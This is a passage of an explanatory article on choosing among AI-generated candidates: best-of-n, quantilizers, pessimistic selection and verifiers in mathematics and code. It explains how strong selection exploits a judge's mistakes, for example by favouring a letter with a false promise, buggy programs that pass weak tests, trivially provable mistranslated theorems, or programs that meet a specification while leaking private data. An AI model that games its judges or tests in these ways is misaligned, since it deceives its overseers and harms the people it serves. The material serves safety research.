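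With a density cap of 10, the top-10% rule has the highest average percentile, as the quantilizer proof implies. It also has a higher KL divergence, because it moves further from the proposer on average. If the designers limited KL divergence instead, best-of-n would have the higher average percentile. Best-of-26 has the same divergence as the top-10% rule, 2.30 nats, and an average percentile of 96.3, but it can make a letter 26 times as likely as it is under the proposer.

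All four rules with a highest density ratio of 10 send the one-in-10,000 false promise about 0.1% of the time. They differ more in the middle of the ranking. Best-of-10 returns a letter from below the 90th percentile 35% of the time, while the top-10% rule never does. But a harmful letter just above the 90th percentile becomes ten times as likely under the top-10% rule, compared with about four times as likely under best-of-10.

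### When only the bad letter passes

A fixed bar can be the riskiest of these rules, even though "good enough" sounds more cautious than "best". In the earlier list of five possible letters, the false promise scored 10, the true story about one family scored 9, and the list of what each gift buys scored 8. With a bar of 8, 15% of letters pass, and each becomes 6.7 times as likely. With a bar of 9, 5% pass, and each becomes 20 times as likely. With a bar of 9.5, only the false promise passes, so the system keeps drawing until it finds one, which takes about 10,000 draws on average, and always sends it. Best-of-10,000 also draws 10,000 letters, but it sends the false promise 63% of the time.

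The same thing can happen when nobody has moved the bar. Suppose a bar of 8 works well for the winter appeal, and the food bank then asks for a letter explaining why it lost a year of donations to a bad investment. Perhaps no honest letter scores above 7, while a dishonest one scores 9. A quantilizer would mostly send an honest letter with a mediocre score, but no honest letter would pass the fixed bar, however many the proposer writes. A fixed bar selects mildly on easy requests and very strongly on hard ones, where people's own honest work is probably most likely to fall short.

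Limiting the number of tries prevents the worst of this. If the system stops after T draws, no letter can become more than T times as likely as in a single draw, because the system can only return something it drew. With the bar at 9.5 and a limit of 100, the system sends the false promise 1% of the time, about as often as under best-of-100. The other 99% of the time, no draw meets the bar, and the system needs a fallback.

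If no letter passes, the system could return one more ordinary draw without checking its score. The density cap is then T + 1, and most of the letters are plain imitations. It could instead return the best of the rejected letters, which keeps the cap at T but abandons the minimum standard. Or it could hand the request to a member of staff. This takes staff time, but if the system asks for help on 99% of requests, staff will see that the bar is too high. The automatic fallbacks can hide this unless someone counts how often the system uses them.

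A bar does have one advantage over a top-fraction rule. If all the candidates are bad, a quantilizer still returns one of the least bad, whereas a bar with a human fallback returns none. The food bank could combine the two rules by picking from the top 10% and asking a person whenever the chosen letter scores below 6.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n does not rely entirely on one possibly mistaken score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* presents it as a way to approximate the tilted distribution, which has the highest possible average score for its KL divergence. In an example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n stays well below this optimum until n reaches about 50, while the soft version comes close to it at every n if λ is large enough.

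If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the soft rule's actual output is at most

(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2λ)).

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its second factor grows very quickly as λ falls. At λ = 0.1 that factor is about 5,500, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats in the worst case takes about 55,000 candidates. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tighter bound in the same paper gives a gap of at most 0.04 nats with 100 candidates.

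Softening reduces average movement and does little about rare harms. If the food bank used its original scores with λ = 1 and a very large number of candidates, the five letters would have these probabilities:

| Letter | Score | Base policy | Top 10% | Soft choice, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| True story about one family | 9 | 4.99% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
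| List of what each gift buys | 8 | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Plain appeal | 6 | 25% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Last year's letter | 5 | 60% | 0% | 10.0% |
| *Average score* | | *5.75* | *8.50* | *7.93* |

The soft rule sends the false promise more than twice as often as the top-10% rule and still has a lower average score. But its KL divergence is only 1.14 nats, compared with 1.96 for the top-10% rule, because it often sends ordinary letters. The soft rule might suit designers who worry about a small general decline in quality, but it is a poor choice for those who worry about fraud.

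Results with real systems have been modest. Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness on a simulated robot arm, choosing among 75 candidate movements at a time. Very sharp selection tended to pick movements whose scores were overestimated, while very soft selection made too little use of the scores that were useful. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error they introduced.

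Drawing fewer candidates may work just as well. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find combinations of judge and task where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, and chose to draw fewer candidates for those. They then tested this choice on the other half. In the six combinations with this problem, drawing fewer candidates raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, and a soft rule gained the same amount. Across all 65 combinations, drawing fewer candidates gained 0.9 points and the soft rule 0.7, because most of the judges did not have the problem.

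### What an inaccurate score costs

Huang and colleagues ask how close any selection rule can come to the best possible result when the score is imperfect. They measure the judge by ε², its average squared error on the base policy's ordinary answers. They then compare the system with a better policy that the designers would like to match, and call the difference in average true quality the system's "regret".

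The better policy is harder to match when coverage is poor, meaning that the base policy rarely gives the answers the better policy would. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a number C. For each answer, they take the better policy's probability of giving it divided by the base policy's, and C is the average of this ratio over the better policy's own answers. If the better policy sends only the best 5% of the food bank's ordinary letters, in their usual proportions, it is 20 times as likely as the base policy to send each of them, so C is 20. A higher C means poorer coverage.

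Leaving out a constant factor, and provided N is large enough compared with C, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R × C × ln(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²),

where R is the highest possible quality. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because stronger selection finds more of the judge's mistakes. It comes from a standard inequality:

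average error after selection ≤ √(average density ratio after selection × ε²).

Best-of-N never has a density ratio above N, which gives the term √(N × ε²).

Suppose ε is 0.001, and treat R, C and the logarithm as 1. With 100 candidates, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000, the first falls to 0.0001 but the second rises to 0.1. The best N is therefore about 100, and the regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), or 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that this rate is the best that best-of-N can guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no rule can guarantee regret below about √(C × ε²), which here is 0.001. Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N can therefore be ten times the theoretical minimum.

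In some cases the gap disappears. Suppose the better policy makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base policy does. Tuned best-of-N is then nearly optimal if M is close to C. Problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition. For example, if 5% of the base policy's answers are right, a policy that gives only right answers, in their original proportions, makes each of them exactly 20 times as likely.

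This error term differs from Taylor's limit, which multiplies the average size of the error by the density cap. In the earlier example, where one letter in 10,000 does $1 million of damage, Taylor's limit with a cap of 100 was $10,000, while the squared-error formula gives $100,000. But if every letter is overrated by 0.1 points, Taylor's limit is 10 points and the formula gives only 1. Taylor's limit is therefore tighter when a judge is badly wrong about something rare, and the squared-error formula is tighter when the judge is slightly wrong everywhere.

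### A more pessimistic rule

Best-of-N uses one number for two jobs. Raising N makes the search more thorough and also makes selection stronger. Huang and colleagues separate these with a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second setting, β, for caution. It maximises

average score − β × χ²,

where χ² is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over the base policy's answers. Because the difference is squared, large departures from the base policy are especially expensive.

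The method works as follows:

1. The system draws N candidates and scores them.
2. It finds a cut-off, λ, at which the average of (score − λ)/β over the candidates is 1, counting every candidate below the cut-off as zero. (This λ is unrelated to the softness setting above.)
3. It gives each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below the cut-off. The weight is the density ratio the candidate should have.
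4. It goes through a batch of candidates in order and accepts each one with probability equal to its weight divided by the highest weight possible. It returns the first one it accepts.
5. If it accepts none, it returns an ordinary draw from the base policy.

With β = 0.2, the cut-off for the food bank's five letters is almost exactly 7. A letter's density ratio is five times the number of points it scores above 7, so it is 15 for the false promise, 10 for the family story, 5 for the list and zero for the other two. The average score is 8.50, the same as under the top-10% rule, but the system sends the false promise 0.15% of the time instead of 0.1%. It accepts one draw in 15 on average.

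Once N is large enough, drawing more candidates doesn't make selection stronger, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the theoretical minimum. In the simplified example, this takes about 1,000 draws, compared with 100 for the best version of best-of-N. But the right β depends on ε and C, which the designers usually don't know.

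A KL penalty would work less well because it could require many more draws. It leads to the tilted distribution, whose density ratios can reach about e^(R/β), and accepting or rejecting candidates one at a time takes about as many draws as the highest ratio. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million draws. With the χ² penalty, the highest ratio is roughly R/β, or 20.

### The mathematics tests

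Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers to each question with small language models and scored them with four learned judges. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single ordinary answer, for two of the proposers with the smallest and largest judges. "Pessimistic" refers to the χ² method.

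| Proposer and test | Smallest judge, best-of-8,192 | Smallest judge, pessimistic | Largest judge, best-of-8,192 | Largest judge, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −5.6% | −0.7% | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

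Caution usually prevented a loss with the weak judge but sometimes gave up a gain with the strong one, most clearly for Mistral on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that the strong judge gave its highest scores only to right answers. When a judge scores answers this way, more selection can only help. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, especially on MMLU, which had only about 200 questions.

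The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. That fits the theory, since all these answers were either right or wrong. In a more open-ended test, another language model compared answers to 128 questions, but the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

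The experiments also used a different fallback from the one in the algorithm. If the pessimistic method accepted nothing, it returned the best-of-N answer. At low values of β, the method often accepted nothing and so behaved like best-of-N, the rule it was meant to improve on, which caused a small dip in accuracy.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that cautious rules can miss outstanding answers when the score is informative. It proposes adjusting caution to the shape of the score distribution's upper tail. This requires no labelled answers, but a few very high scores can mean either that those answers are excellent or that the judge is badly wrong about them. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a lower n would help, the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing, while a measure that used known right answers was very accurate. They didn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

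### Does winning matter more than the average?

Adam Block, who helped develop the pessimistic method, later defended best-of-n. He and Ved Sriraman argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that average true quality is often the wrong measure. Developers usually train judges on comparisons between answers, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, so nobody observes a numerical quality, and perhaps none exists. Multiplying all the scores by ten also changes the squared error, even though best-of-n would still make the same choices.

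Sriraman and Block use the win rate instead. This is the chance that the system's answer is truly better than an ordinary draw from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the judge in a similar way, by how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order. If this error rate is e, the shortfall in win rate under best-of-N is at most a constant times

N × e × ln(1/e) + (what the better policy does beyond the cap).

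The second term is the probability that the better policy gives to answers in excess of a density cap of about N/ln(1/e), which best-of-N can't reproduce. Provably, no rule that draws and scores candidates can guarantee much less than this, so by this measure best-of-N with the right N is nearly optimal, and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative in some cases.

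Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalise a policy for any probability above a density cap of M. They set the penalty at the highest possible score, so exceeding the cap can never improve the penalised score. The optimal policy then samples from the top 1/M of the base policy's answers by score. In practice, the system draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. Up to N = M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Beyond that, more candidates only make the estimate of the top fraction more accurate, and the win rate according to the judge comes within 1/N of its limit, 1 − 1/(2M).

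This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Taylor derived it in 2015 as protection against unknown harms. Sriraman and Block, who don't cite her paper, arrived at it by asking how to win the most comparisons. Because M needs tuning too, Sriraman and Block expect developers who don't need protection against a large N to keep using best-of-n.

The guarantee is weaker if the rival answers come from a model other than the base policy. The error terms grow with the largest density ratio between the two models, and the term 1/N becomes √(M/N). With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the term is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

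### What the win rate leaves out

The two papers disagree about best-of-n mainly because they count losses differently, which matters a great deal for safety. Suppose the food bank uses M = 100, so 1% of its letters make the false promise. By the judge's ratings, the system beats an ordinary draw 99.5% of the time. If letters with the false promise are actually the worst of all, the real win rate is about 98.5%. That rate is the same whether each false promise costs the charity $1,000 or $1 billion, but the average cost per letter rises from $10 to $10 million.

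Measuring the judge by how often it orders two random letters correctly misses the same problem. This judge is excellent by that measure because it gets the order wrong only when exactly one of the two letters makes the false promise, which happens in about 2 of every 10,000 pairs.

Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the earlier proofs against best-of-n rely on rare answers with very large differences in quality, which hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that if quality is unbounded, even a tiny rate of misordered pairs is compatible with an arbitrarily large loss in average quality, under any selection rule. They argue that such averages are often artificial. That is reasonable for a chatbot's poems, where "ten times better" has no clear meaning, but much less convincing for harms that people can count, such as deaths or money lost to fraud.

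Since a quantilizer does well by both standards, the dispute affects the choice of M more than the choice of rule. M = 100 lowers the food bank's win rate by about one percentage point, so by that measure the food bank might as well use it. But if each false promise costs $1 million, the average cost is $100 × M per letter. A charity that can tolerate only $1,000 per letter then has to keep M at or below 10, which a developer who tuned M on win rates alone would have no reason to do.

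### Cutting off the top

If the worst mistakes are at the very top of the ranking, the system could leave the top out. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or even always taking the action at the 99th.

The food bank can easily do this by drawing 1,000 letters, discarding the 10 with the highest scores and picking at random from the next 90. It then almost never sends the false promise, which outscores everything else. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an answer on an AI safety question site, calls the idea plausible but notes that it has no provable guarantee of helping. The cut does keep most of the original guarantee. The remaining 9% of letters become 11.1 times as likely instead of 10 times, and the average percentile falls from 95 to 94.5. The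 system is therefore slightly worse on both counts if harm could be anywhere in the ranking, but if harm is concentrated at the top, the cut removes it with little loss.

So the designers need some evidence about where the judge fails. Gui and colleagues tested a judge with and without the question. When it was given both question and answer, the 1% of answers it rated highest were right 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, its top 1% were right 3.1 points less often than average. Discarding the top-rated answers would be sensible if the judge had only the answer, but probably wasteful if it also had the question.

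According to one reply on LessWrong, if you know exactly how true quality and the judge's errors are distributed, you can work out which percentile is best and should always choose it. In the earlier example with good and poor letters and heavy-tailed Cauchy errors, that is the 75th percentile, where 72% of letters are good. No version of best-of-n does better than about 63%. But according to the same reply, the best percentile can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, only 68% of letters at the 75th percentile would be good, while best-of-1,000 would reach 97%.

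Another reply is that the cut is acceptable for modest tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough. For something like curing cancer, people want the system to do what humans almost never do, so a rule that excludes unusually high scorers may also exclude the cure. The system also can't safely reach a cure by choosing a 99th-percentile action at every step, because a hundred such choices in a row would be very unlike what a person would do.

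### Can anyone train a quantilizer?

*Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 article by Forethought's Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes a different way to make AI systems less inclined to gamble. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about quantilizers, one of the two called them a cool idea but said that how to train one was an open problem. Christiano had raised much the same objection in 2015.

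In a system like the food bank's, the charity can draw letters and rank them, as the reply to Christiano suggested, without training a quantilizer. The main limit is that a very small q requires many draws, which might be practical for short letters but not for months of work by an autonomous agent.

The objection is much stronger for a single model meant to have this restraint built in. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model toward the tilted distribution, which has no fixed density cap. Developers could instead train a model to imitate letters from the top 10%, as Carey did with recordings of games. But, as with any learned imitation, a small error could make a harmful letter far more than ten times as likely. Keeping selection outside the model avoids this extra error and lets the designers change q without retraining.

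## In mathematics and code, how far does the checker limit the gains?

The gains from selecting among proposals are limited by how well the judge can tell good proposals from bad ones. Mathematics and programming are good places to measure this limit because answers are usually either right or wrong, and researchers can check which. Researchers call the judge a verifier, which may be a set of tests that runs a program, a proof checker or a learned model.

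### Finding a right answer and returning one

It is easy to confuse two success rates. One is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system with a perfect verifier would succeed whenever at least one of its proposals was right. The chance that a system with an imperfect verifier returns a right answer also depends on the verifier's mistakes.

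Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right, and all of them pass. About 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass, so about half of the accepted answers (100 of 199) are right. Drawing more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right.

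Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. If the verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, it accepts a share s = τp + f(1 − p) of all attempts. The system then returns a right answer with probability

(τp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k].

The part in square brackets is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. The fraction in front is the ceiling. In the example, the results are:

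| Attempts (k) | Perfect verifier returns a right answer | This verifier returns a right answer | This verifier returns a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50.3% | 49.7% | almost 0% |

With ten attempts, the verifier's mistakes hardly reduce the number of right answers. With 1,000, they halve it.

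The ceiling is easier to calculate using odds. Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/f. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the multiplier is 100, so they become 100 to 99. With the same verifier, the ceiling falls to about 9% on a harder problem where only one attempt in 1,000 is right. Rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling. If the verifier in the original example rejected half of them, the ceiling would be 34%. If a verifier never accepted wrong answers, rejecting some right ones would only increase the number of attempts needed.

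Average success rates can also mislead, because problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's analysis of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

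### Learned verifiers and automatic tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, introduced selection with a trained verifier and tested it on GSM8K, a new set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict those marks. On new problems, the system used best-of-100, choosing the solution with the highest predicted chance of being right.

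With the full training data, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so selection helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With little training data, selection didn't help.

Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400 and then fell, as it often does under learned preference scores. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that larger batches contained more solutions that could fool the verifier. They got better results by letting several of the top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A large proposer with a small verifier also beat a small proposer with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough clues instead of checking the reasoning.

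In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding a right answer and how much in choosing it. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, programming contests, and mathematics problems written for the proof checker Lean. They also drew 250 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues.

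The share of the software issues with at least one attempt that passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Several attempts from a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt from a better model. In one comparison, five attempts per issue from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue from GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

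The results were very different on MATH, which has no automatic tests. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, taking the one with the highest learned score, and weighting the votes by score. All three methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts. With the smaller Llama model, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the best method's success rate only from 40.5% to 41.4%, while a perfect verifier's would have risen from 82.9% to 98.4%.

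Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, even on problems the model rarely solved. The right answers were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to check.

In their software result, the same tests chose the program and graded it, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. The tests could also reject correct programs. About 11% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, and in 35 of 122 contest problems the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

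### Why a weaker model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that models wrote for short Python exercises from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They chose programs using the original tests and graded them using extended versions of both benchmarks, which are stricter because they have many more tests. They used at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

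Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be wrong than those written by stronger models. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Retrying until a program passes the checker can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first try, no number of attempts will let the weak model match it. In these experiments, several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

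Stroebl and colleagues also give a simplified version with figures they measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It treats 58% of the exercises as easy and 42% as hard. The model's attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy exercises and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. By Iyengar's formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy exercise but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Generating programs until one passes therefore raises overall accuracy from 56% to at most 72%.

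Most of that gain comes early. The first attempt ends the search with a correct program 56% of the time and with a wrong one 11% of the time. For the second attempt, the figures are 8.5% and 6.1%, and for the third, 2.8% and 3.9%. By the third attempt, most of the remaining exercises are hard, so the search is more likely to end with a hidden bug than with a working program. If a bug does as much harm as a working program does good, the system should stop after two attempts and return nothing. If a bug does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all.

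The real programs gave similar results. When the penalty for a bug was four times the reward for a working program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models tested this way, even if computing was free.

One of Iyengar's findings seems to contradict this. On the same HumanEval exercises, the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes so few wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With these acceptance rates, a passing program is right 88% of the time if the weak model wrote it and 97% if the strong one did. But the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, so developers need to measure a verifier again whenever they improve the proposer.

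### How often do tests accept wrong programs?

Larger software projects have the same problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench and its curated version, SWE-bench Verified, run only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original issue. A new fix can therefore pass while breaking something those files don't cover.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write tests for previously untested code near each fix. They also had it write deliberately faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, then added new tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing fixes from the 30 leading systems, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 fixes failed because they would break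 if a database password was a number instead of text.

Some of those rejections could be mistakes, since a strict test can require details that a valid solution doesn't need. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the team inspected all 500 tasks before reporting its main results and found 53 with new tests tied to the details of the original fix. The team revised or removed those tests, but the count of 2,184 still depends on the remaining tests being fair.

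Tests for programming contests seem to do better, perhaps because their writers expect people to submit wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 fixes by language models that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's fuller tests rejected four, or 1.85%. The paper also cites a check of 101 examples that found a rate of 6.5%.

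### Voting, comparing and combining

A system without automatic tests can use voting, which returns the most common answer among its attempts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this with 32 attempts per problem, on problems where some attempts were right and some wrong. Voting chose correctly more than 99% of the time when most attempts were right. When most were wrong, it chose correctly 39% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 19% of the time on GSM8K. Voting can make a reliable model more reliable, but it can't find the one good answer in 100, as selection needs to do on hard problems.

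A verifier can find such an answer, but a single mistaken score can also decide the result. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) compared two ways of using scores for 128 attempts. Returning the attempt with the highest score was on average more than 10 percentage points less accurate than adding up the scores of the attempts that reached each answer and returning the answer with the highest total. With the second method, a single overrated attempt can decide the result on its own only if its score exceeds the total for every other answer.

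Some newer verifiers are language models that reason before they judge. In *GenSelect* (2025), the model reads several solutions together and picks the best. The paper cites evidence that even leading models can be poor at checking a single solution but find more errors when they compare several. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), however, a verifier trained for the job scored 16 solutions together and beat GenSelect on all five sets of mathematics problems, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The GenSelect judge in that test was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have done better.

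Another option is to combine several judges, but they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on 500 MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. A single judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.84. Taking the majority of nine judgements raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4% and lowered the multiplier slightly, to 1.79. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With 64 candidates, using nine judgements instead of one raised accuracy there by 4.8 points.

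Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 verifiers in a system called Weaver, which turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Weaver needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. The method assumes the verifiers' mistakes are independent, so two verifiers that make the same mistakes would seem more reliable than they are.

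Weaver chose among 100 answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table compares Weaver with other methods, and with voting and a trained verifier from the experiment with 32 attempts. The last column shows what share of the gap between choosing an answer at random and choosing with a perfect verifier each method closed.

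| Method | Questions | One answer | Chosen answer | Perfect verifier | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Four sets | 68.4% | 72.2% | 91.9% | 16% |
| Plain average of ten scoring models | Four sets | 68.4% | 69.1% | 91.9% | 3% |
| Weaver | Four sets | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Most common answer | Countdown | 57% | 75.3% | 100% | 43% |
| Trained verifier | Countdown | 57% | 96.9% | 100% | 93% |
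| Most common answer | GSM8K | 66% | 75.4% | 100% | 28% |
| Trained verifier | GSM8K | 66% | 76.5% | 100% | 31% |

The Countdown and GSM8K rows include only problems with both right and wrong attempts, so a perfect verifier would reach 100%. The trained verifier did far better on Countdown than on GSM8K, perhaps because checking a proposed Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic.

Weaver's result may not hold as widely as the table suggests. Iyengar used the scores released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues to select the highest-scoring answer to each question. The selected answers were right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH but only about 43% on GPQA, where using a single judge gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of these questions, with a newer Llama model writing the answers. They also describe fitting separate weights for easier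 and harder questions, grouped by the share of answers that were right, which would be unknown for a new question. A developer considering such a system should first test it on the intended task.

### Models that check their own proofs

Contest proofs are harder to verify than final answers because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. Without special training, models are also poor at checking their own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and then assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

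In DeepSeekMath-V2, researchers first trained a verifier to grade proofs as experts had, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Since the verifier could give the right grade while inventing errors, they trained another model to check that the reported errors were real. They then trained the proof writer to assess its own proofs, and about a quarter of its reward depended on the honesty of that assessment, so admitting a flaw earned more than hiding it.

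For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It kept the best, rewrote them to address the errors it had found, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

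Across these two contests and China's 2024 olympiad, the proofs of all 20 fully solved problems passed every check. On the other four problems, the system usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. Four problems are too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass 64 checks by the same model. If the model can't detect a certain kind of error, repeating the check 64 times may not help.

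### What a proof checker changes

A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a precise language, and checks that every step follows from the rules. Apart from bugs in the checker or extra assumptions that someone has allowed, it accepts no false proofs, so f in Iyengar's formula is zero and the ceiling is 100%.

An exact checker removes the obstacle that Stroebl and colleagues found. A weaker model can match a stronger one if it has any chance of writing the proof and gets enough attempts. When Brown and colleagues tested this on 130 problems in Lean, both Llama models, given repeated attempts, solved a larger share than GPT-4o did in one. The remaining limit is the number of attempts needed to find a proof, and an exact checker is little help if only one attempt in a billion succeeds.

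The error term that Huang and colleagues found for best-of-n, √(N × ε²), also disappears because the score is never wrong, so adding candidates cannot make the result worse.

The theorem still has to mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal theorem only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is even easier to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction.

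Selection makes this worse if the system also translates the theorem into formal language, which Brown and colleagues suggest so that proof checkers can be used on ordinary mathematics. Suppose 1% of translations are accidentally trivial, so that any attempt proves them, while the rest are faithful and each attempt to prove one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the system draws a new translation with each attempt, about 91% of the proofs that pass will be of the wrong theorem. These are also false acceptances, but the mistake is in the statement instead of the proof.

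The remedy is to have people agree on the formal statement before the search begins. They then need to check only one statement, no matter how many proofs the system tries, and it is usually much shorter than the proof.

An exact check also covers only the property stated in the theorem. A proof that passes can do little harm, because people use it only to learn that the theorem is true. But a program can satisfy its specification and still send private data to a stranger. If one attempt in 100 passes, keeping only the attempts that pass can make such a program up to 100 times as likely as it was under the proposer.

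### When the checker is someone's approval

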